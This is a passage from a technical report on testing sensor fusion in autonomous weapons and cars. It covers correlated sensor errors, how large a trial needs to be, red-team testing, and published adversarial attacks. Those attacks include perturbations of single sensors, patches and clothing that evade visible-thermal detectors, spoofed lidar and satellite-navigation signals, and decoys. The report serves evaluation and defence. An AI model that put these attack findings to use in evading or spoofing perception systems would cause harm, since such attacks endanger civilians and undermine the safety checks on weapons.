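| Fog | 1,000 | 110 | 165 | 58 | 18 |
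| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 60 | 6 |

A supplier who tested only in clear weather could truthfully report that the errors were close to independent. In fog, both sensors misidentify the same 5.8% of civilian vehicles. If the share of the weapon's encounters that take place in fog rises from a tenth to half, the joint error rate rises from 0.6% to 2.9%.

The breakdown also helps locate the cause. If the errors were independent within each kind of weather, there would be about 20 joint errors. The mix of weather therefore explains why there are more than 6 but leaves about 40 of the 60 unexplained. Something else must make particular vehicles in fog hard for both sensors to identify. The cause might be distance, or a class of truck whose outline resembles a launcher when its details blur.

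When the camera cues the infrared imager, the imager examines only the 200 vehicles that the camera has misidentified, so the mission log contains only the top row of the two-by-two table. An analyst can see that the imager wrongly confirmed 60 of the 200, but not that its error rate on ordinary vehicles is much lower, and so can't calculate a correlation from the log. The uncued run over every vehicle, recommended earlier, supplies the missing row, provided testers record cued and uncued looks separately. Suppose the cue itself leads the imager to accept another 30 of the camera's false reports. If the looks were pooled, the table would show 90 joint errors, and an analyst would attribute all of them to the sensors, although a software change could remove 30.

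Conditions can also matter in combination. Cao and colleagues found that both sensors missed 82% of distant pedestrians from whom the lidar received few returns, 2.6 times the rate for all objects. They also found that the combined effect of distance and the density of lidar returns was larger than the whole effect of viewing direction. They concluded that no single-variable rule could capture the failures.

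Testers can't examine every combination, however. Three kinds of weather, four ranges, ten classes and two kinds of look make 240 combinations. If 10,000 encounters were spread evenly, each combination would get about 42, and the 60 joint errors would average one for every four combinations. Testers therefore need to choose the most important combinations before the trial, using the known physics of each sensor. If they search for patterns only afterwards, they will find some that are due to chance.

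Testers can then sample the difficult conditions more heavily. If half of the 10,000 encounters took place in fog, the trial would yield about 290 joint errors there, enough to compare ranges and classes. To estimate the overall rate of joint errors, testers would weight fog by its expected share of operations. They would need to record the conditions of every encounter. *Learning to fuse with side information for multi-sensor ATR* (Rabin, Scherreik and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a fusion system can use such records to identify targets better. Testers could use the same records to sort the errors by condition.

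### How many encounters a trial needs

When dependence is as strong as in the two-by-two example, testers can often refute a claim of independence with a modest trial. At that example's error rates, 1,000 encounters would produce 6 joint errors on average, compared with 0.6 if the errors were independent. Three or more joint errors would occur about 94% of the time at the actual rate, but only about 2% of the time under independence.

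Showing that joint failures are rare takes much longer. If the true joint failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent encounters is (1 − p)^N. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 encounters, which is where the earlier figure for 95% confidence comes from. If one joint failure occurs, the trial needs about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim. At 50 independent encounters a day, even the shorter trial would last 600 days.

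A system that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. If its true joint failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a joint failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A supplier may therefore have good reason to want a shorter test, and an assessor should not treat a single joint failure as proof that the system is unsafe.

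If two sensors fail independently, testers can test each one separately and need only show that its error rate is below 1 in 100. But they would also have to show that the correlation between the sensors' errors is no more than about 0.01. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data this would take in the best case, where the true correlation is exactly zero.

A correlation estimated from N encounters then has a standard error of about 1/√N. For 95% confidence that the true value is below 0.01, 1.645 standard errors must be no more than 0.01, so N must be about 27,000, almost as many encounters as the direct test needs. A stricter target does not restore the advantage, because both requirements grow by the same factor as the permitted joint failure rate falls. The estimate is also rough, since 27,000 encounters would contain only about three joint failures even if the errors were independent.

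Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) are more hopeful about driving. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, they concluded that testers can feasibly demonstrate the reliability of a majority vote among several sensors if the errors are only weakly dependent. Someone still has to justify the assumption of weak dependence.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also accepts redundancy as a way to reduce testing of automated vehicles. For the calculation, it describes a binomial model, which assumes independent errors, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence. The paper treats shared failure modes as the main threat to the method's validity and calls thorough documentation of the independence analysis critical. For a weapon, an assessor should ask which model the supplier used and what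 evidence supports the assumed level of dependence. Physical arguments and component tests can provide some of that evidence, but a small trial without joint failures adds little.

### Frames and independent encounters

All these sample sizes count independent encounters. A trial may contain far fewer of these than images, because errors tend to repeat from one frame to the next. Berk and colleagues point out that a low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object can affect a sensor for several seconds, while general weather conditions change its error rate for minutes or hours.

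Suppose an aircraft makes 300 passes over different vehicles and records 100 frames on each pass, or 30,000 in total. If the outcomes of frames in the same pass have a correlation of 0.5, each pass provides about as much evidence as two independent frames, so the whole trial provides as much as roughly 600. If no joint failures occur, the trial supports a joint failure rate below about 1 in 200, whereas 30,000 independent frames would support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the 300 passes covered only ten vehicles, the evidence would be weaker still, because a misleading feature of one vehicle could recur on every pass over it.

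Independent encounters must also represent the vehicles and places the weapon will meet. If testers add difficult civilian vehicles such as crane trucks, they have to report those results separately or weight them by how common the vehicles are.

A valid result at 95% confidence does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement. Berk and colleagues illustrate this with a group of systems of which only 20% are good enough. If the test wrongly passes 5% of the bad systems and wrongly rejects half of the good ones, about 30% of the systems that pass are bad. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an explicit estimate of the system's likely reliability and updates it with the test results. In a military trial, a supplier's confidence that the sensors are independent could strongly influence the starting estimate, so the assessor should repeat the calculation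 with a more pessimistic estimate. If the conclusion changes, the trial was too small to settle the question.

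## Testing resistance to deception

The trials described so far estimate how often sensors fail together on undisguised vehicles. Their error rates can't support the claim, often made by suppliers, that fusion also resists decoys, camouflage and jamming, because an opponent looks for the inputs on which the sensors fail together.

### Why accident rates do not carry over

A trial estimates the average joint failure rate over all types of scene. This is the sum of w × j, where w is the share of encounters that take place in each type of scene and j is the proportion of those encounters in which both sensors fail. An opponent who can choose the scene can raise the joint failure rate to the largest j among the types available.

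In the earlier crane truck example, crane trucks made up 0.5% of objects, and both classifiers labelled 90% of them as launchers. In ordinary traffic, this fault produces joint errors on 0.45% of objects. If an opponent discovers the fault and puts out crane trucks as bait, the joint error rate on the bait is 90%, which is 200 times the rate in ordinary traffic, even though neither sensor has become worse.

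Longer trials do little to reveal rare weaknesses. Suppose one unusual combination of vehicle and surroundings deceives both sensors every time but occurs only once in a million ordinary encounters. A trial of 30,000 encounters has a 3% chance of including it. An opponent who finds it once can use it against every weapon with the same software.

Testers therefore need a red team, a group of people who play the opponent. If the team makes 20 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the kinds of disguise the team tried, with the knowledge and time it had. An assessor should ask how much the team knew about the software, and whether it could revise a disguise after seeing the result.

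### Deceiving one sensor or both

The case for fusion is that an opponent has to fake several signatures consistently. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying assumption that if an opponent can't deceive every sensor at once, a fusion algorithm can in principle rely on one that has not been deceived. For example, paint on an obstacle changes a camera image but barely affects a lidar's distance measurements. *Agent-OBJ* (2026), a paper on self-driving perception, also says that a unified attack on a fused system is harder than an attack on one sensor.

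To pass as a launcher to a camera, an infrared imager and a radar, a decoy needs the right outline, a plausible pattern of heat and the right radar reflections. All three have to appear in the same place and hold up from every direction the weapon might approach. Whether the opponent has to do all this work depends on the fusion rule and on the purpose of the deception:

| Opponent's aim | AND rule | OR rule |
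|---|---|---|
| Make a decoy pass as a launcher | Must deceive both sensors | Must deceive either one |
| Hide a real launcher | Must deceive either one | Must deceive both sensors |

Suppose each disguise fools its sensor 40% of the time, independently of the other. Under the AND rule, a decoy must fool both sensors, so its chance of success falls from 40% with a single sensor to 16%. A hidden launcher has to fool only one of the two, so its chance of escaping rises from 40% to 64%.

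The 16% figure is optimistic, because an opponent designs the two disguises together and keeps the combinations that deceive both sensors. In practice, fusion fails against deception mainly when one sensor dominates the result or when one object deceives several sensors.

### Camera-led fusion in cars

Recent evidence of dominance comes from self-driving cars. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. They altered recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with eight camera disturbances (seven kinds of blur and a lens distortion) and three radar disturbances, disturbing only one sensor at a time.

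They scored the two detectors, RADIANT and CRN, by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. This measure combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, then averages the result over object classes. The table gives scores before and after some of the strongest disturbances.

| Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: strong Gaussian blur | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.473 → 0.353 |
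| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 0.380 → 0.365 | 0.575 → 0.530 |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | 0.380 → 0.370 | 0.575 → 0.559 |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | 0.380 → 0.372 | 0.575 → 0.537 |

The undisturbed scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so camera and radar scores can't be compared directly. Within each test, the blur cut both detectors' scores by about 25%, while the worst radar disturbance cut them by 4% and 8%. For the models that estimate distance, strong blur multiplied the average error by two to five, whereas radar distances wrong by 200% raised it by only 13% to 21%.

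The strengths of a blur and a radar disturbance can't be compared on a common scale, so the exact ratio between their effects means little. The camera figures may understate the effect of camera disturbances, because the researchers altered only the front camera's images and nuScenes cars carry six cameras. Several unrelated disturbances left the detectors with nearly the same scores, about 0.27 and 0.35, which would make sense if the detectors had lost most of the objects ahead of the car and kept those in view of the other cameras.

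Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to camera-led design. The detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal, and give less weight to those with low confidence. This removes many false radar points, but it can also remove a correct radar measurement of an object that the camera missed, just as a cued sensor never examines what the directing sensor overlooks.

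If disturbing the radar in a test changes almost nothing, a supplier may present the result as resistance to radar spoofing. It may equally mean that the radar contributes little and so can't be confirming the camera's classification. Testers can distinguish the two explanations by disturbing the camera while the radar data stay correct. If the system then fails, the radar was not providing an effective check.

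### Earlier work on single-source disturbances

Earlier research explains how a fused system can come to depend on one sensor without anyone intending it. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analysed a simple model in which the correct output y depends on three properties:

y = a·z₁ + b·z₂ + c·z₃

Only the first sensor measures z₁, only the second measures z₂, and both measure z₃. A fusion model can take z₃ from either sensor, with weights g₁ and g₂. Any weights that add up to c give the correct output on clean data, so the model's accuracy there can't be used to determine how it divides c between the sensors.

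Suppose c is 10 and the model gives the camera a weight of 9 and the radar a weight of 1. A one-unit error in the camera's measurement of z₃ then shifts the output by 9, while the same error in the radar's measurement shifts it by 1. Equal weights would limit the shift to 5 in either case, but nothing in ordinary training favors them.

Kim and Ghosh then tested a car detector that combines camera and lidar data. Random noise on one sensor at a time lowered its average precision on the easiest group of cars from 76.4% to as low as 47.4%, depending on which sensor was noisy. Training with noise on one sensor at a time raised this worst-case score to 71.7%, while training with noise on both sensors at once raised it only to 61.5%. However, training with noise on one sensor at a time also lowered precision on moderately difficult cars in clean data from 72.7% to 67.1%.

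Random noise is a mild test, because an opponent can search for the most damaging change. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, ran this kind of search against a detector with three inputs: a camera image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map from a pair of cameras. They made small digital changes to one input and left the other two correct. Average precision on cars fell from 93.5% to 14.3% when they changed the camera image, to 1.6% when they changed the lidar depth map and to 3.6% when they changed the depth map from the pair of cameras.

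Averaging the three inputs' results did not help, with scores between 3.1% and 12.6%. One extreme value can move an average by any amount. If two sensors each score an object at −2 for "launcher" and a deceived third scores it at +10, the average is +2, which favors the label even though two of the three scores are against it. Majority voting would avoid this failure.

*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) examines whether an opponent can defeat a fused system by attacking only its less important sensor. The 2022 results suggest that this is possible, at least with digital changes, since no input could be compromised safely.

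### One object against several sensors

Tests that use digital changes assume that an opponent can alter the data inside the system. Physical tests are closer to wartime conditions, and in several of them one object defeated two or more sensors.

In 2021, Cao and colleagues placed an altered road obstacle in a miniature street scene. Camera and lidar detection both failed at 85% to 90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. In a sample this small, 17 failures (85%) are compatible with a true failure rate of about 62% to 97%. The researchers had full knowledge of the software, but in computer tests the objects also worked about 75% of the time against fusion algorithms they had not been designed for.

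*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* extended the result to three sensors. On a real test car, two small objects continuously hid another vehicle from lidar, camera and radar.

Visible and infrared sensors are a closer match to military systems. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported a success rate of over 80% for a single object that hid people from both sensors. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested specially designed clothing from all directions at distances of 2 to 15 metres. Three fused detectors missed 73.5% to 79.2% of the people wearing it, compared with 15.2% to 19.6% of people in ordinary clothes.

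The same tests show how much a published success rate depends on the test conditions. When Zhu and colleagues tried the 2023 object from all directions, the fused detectors missed only 28% to 33% of the people carrying it. The team's own figures come from 5,220 image pairs, but only five volunteers and 116 videos, so there were far fewer independent encounters than images.

A visible and a thermal detector, run separately, missed 61.2% and 64.4% of the wearers. The fused detectors did worse than either, but they also missed more people in ordinary clothes, so fusion itself may not be the cause. An OR rule, which reports a person if either detector does, would miss only the wearers that both detectors missed. Based on the two separate figures, that could be anywhere from 26% to 61% of them.

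Keeping the software secret offers limited protection. In computer tests, the most general design caused misses in 76% to 99% of cases against four detection systems it had not been designed for. Eight published defences left the success rate at 70% or more.

According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), altered SAR images can also deceive classifiers, because the classifiers rely too heavily on the background. This result concerns only radar, so it can't show whether the same object would deceive a camera.

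The attacks in the physical tests above all hid real objects or people. None made a harmless object look like a target to two sensors, which is the error that matters most to a critic of a weapon. The tests also used people and road obstacles at short range, so their success rates can't be taken as estimates for military vehicles. But they do refute the general assumption that an opponent can't deceive different sensors at once.

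Tests of deception against combined sensors are still uncommon. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and found that most tested a single sensor, with few real-world trials. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) recommends measuring robustness with the sensors working together. A supplier who tests the camera against camouflage and the radar against false echoes separately has not measured how well the combined system resists deception.

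### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Evidence about false targets comes mainly from war. The law of armed conflict permits decoys and camouflage as ruses, so an assessor should expect them. Their effect is hard to measure even after the fighting stops. Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks to deceive NATO aircraft in Kosovo in 1999, and a year later NATO and its critics still disagreed about how many real tanks the bombing had destroyed.

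Both sides in Ukraine use decoys. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) describes cheap inflatable aircraft, tanks and air defence systems, some from China. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that China is supplying more and more of them to attract Ukrainian drones.

24 Канал's *120 миллионов на надувные самолеты и танки* (2026) relays a Telegraph report, based on trade data, that Russia has imported at least $120 million worth of inflatable decoys from China since February 2022. Udinmwen (2026), in *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, prices decoys at a few hundred dollars each. At that price, $120 million would buy hundreds of thousands, so either many cost far more or the total includes other goods. Spending on decoys also does not measure how many drew fire.

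There is less evidence of decoys' effects. Udinmwen reports that a Russian strike destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16. The strike shows that a decoy can attract a weapon, but not which sensors the attackers used or whether software classified the aircraft. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described a dummy launcher as part of a wider practice of placing conspicuous dummies near better-hidden working equipment. The Ukrainian side had recognised that launcher as a dummy.

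The headline of Udinmwen's article also describes the decoys as "built to fool far more than human eyes". Makers commonly advertise decoys that imitate a vehicle's heat and radar reflections as well as its shape. These descriptions tell readers what a decoy is meant to do. To establish that it deceives a fused system, testers would need to record the decoy and the real vehicle side by side with each sensor, at several distances and angles. Published accounts from the front rarely include such comparisons, and both armies have reasons to publicise their successes and hide their failures.

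Even poor decoys can make a confirmation less reliable if there are enough of them. Suppose an area contains 10 real launchers, and a fused system confirms 80% of launchers and 20% of decoys:

| Decoys in the area | Launchers confirmed | Decoys confirmed | Share of confirmations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 100 | 8 | 20 | 29% |

Sensor performance is the same in every row. Only the number of decoys changes, and the opponent controls it. A Bayesian fusion system that still uses the prior odds from before the decoys arrived will report far too much confidence.

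### False broadcasts and false positions

An opponent can deceive a signals sensor without building anything that looks like a vehicle. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, on the night of 5 January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. A receiver could accurately identify and locate such a transmission and still supply misleading evidence, because the deception is in the message.

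False identity broadcasts work in a similar way. A warship could use AIS, the ship broadcasts described earlier, to pose as a cargo vessel. Radar would still detect a ship at the broadcast position, which would confirm that a ship is there but not what kind of ship it is. Only a sensor that measures the ship's size or shape can test the broadcast identity.

False satellite-navigation signals can mislead the whole system at once. A study listed in the US National Science Foundation's repository tested an attack called FusionRipper on a self-driving car's positioning software. The software combined satellite navigation with other sensors, which many engineers had expected to defeat false signals. In tests on six recordings of real sensor data, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time when the goal was to move the car off the road, and at least 91.3% of the time when the goal was to move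 it onto the wrong side of the road.

Those tests concern cars, and military receivers may have better protection. But if a false signal shifts a weapon's estimate of its position, it causes the shared navigation error described earlier, which comparing the sensors can't reveal.

### What consistency checks catch

A consistency check compares the sensors' results and raises an alarm when they conflict. It works well against deception of one sensor. If a false radar echo appears where the infrared imager has a clear view of empty ground, the system can reject the echo.

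Zhou and colleagues suggest one way to measure disagreement, though they have not tested it. It divides the difference between two distance estimates by their combined uncertainty:

e = |camera distance − radar distance| / (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty)

A tiny constant in the denominator, left out here, prevents division by zero. A check that allows for uncertainty is weakest when the data are poor. Suppose the camera places a vehicle at 400 metres, give or take 30, and the radar places it at 520 metres, give or take 10. The difference is 120 metres and e is 3, so a check with a threshold of 2 raises an alarm. If haze or deliberate interference increases the camera's uncertainty to 80 metres, e falls to 1.3 and the same difference no longer raises an alarm.

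Yang and colleagues tested a defence against the changes they had made to single inputs. They added a small network that compares the three inputs, estimates which one is inconsistent with the others, and reduces its influence. Average precision on cars, which had fallen as low as 1.6%, recovered to between 85.1% and 89.8%. On clean data, the defended system reached 90.6%, about three percentage points below the undefended one. The result is more convincing because they took the defence into account when making the changes.

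The network identified the altered input 93% to 98% of the time on driving data. On kitchen videos with pictures, motion and sound, it was right 73% to 89% of the time about altered inputs and 67% of the time about clean ones. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the kitchen inputs having less information in common. This is a difficulty for design diversity, because the more the sensors' measurements differ, the less there is to compare. A radar and a signals sensor may have quite independent errors, but most of their measurements can't be checked against each other.

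The defence also needed a majority. With three inputs, two can outvote the third, but with only two, a disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's data with a prediction from earlier frames. This might help if the deception starts suddenly, but it would help less against a decoy already in place when the drone arrived. The inputs that form a majority can also be less independent than they look. In the driving tests, two of the three inputs came from cameras, so a physical object that deceived cameras could have corrupted both.

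Deception that is consistent across sensors defeats the cross-check between them. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) examines a false object that appears in the same place to camera and lidar, so that cross-checking seems to confirm it. The researchers simulated the sensors' outputs in software and left physical tests for later. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes false lidar data that stay consistent with the camera image. These data defeated six perception designs, some using lidar alone and some using both sensors, and three specialised defences failed to detect them.

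If a decoy has the shape, heat and radar reflections of a launcher, the sensors agree because their measurements are correct, and only the conclusion that it is a launcher is false. Other kinds of evidence may expose the decoy, such as the absence of tracks, crew or movement over several days, but a weapon that observes an object for a few seconds can't collect such evidence.

### Holding fire on disagreement

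The simplest response to a failed check is to hold fire. This protects civilians from an error or deception that affects only one sensor. A weapon can refrain from acting more easily than a car, which must keep steering or brake even when its sensors conflict. However, an opponent who can't make a decoy that matches a real target on both sensors may still block an attack by disturbing one of them.

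Suppose a radar and an infrared imager each recognise 90% of launchers, independently. A system that requires both sensors to agree engages 81% of them. If the opponent disguises the launchers so that the radar recognises only 20%, the system engages 18%, even though the infrared imager still performs as well as before.

Crews will then be tempted to override the rule, especially since most disagreements are harmless. In this example, the sensors disagree about 18% of undisguised launchers. If 10 launchers in 1,000 are disguised, there will be about 186 disagreements, of which only about 7 involve a disguise. After many harmless disagreements, a crew may start to trust infrared alone, and an opponent then needs to deceive only infrared to make a decoy pass.

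Whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends on the mission. A drone searching for launchers can often wait, look from another angle or ask a person to decide, whereas a ship under missile attack may not have time. Testers should therefore report, for each type of deception, how often the system engages decoys or civilian vehicles and how often it fails to engage real targets. If crews can override a hold, the trials need to include them, since their decisions affect both rates.
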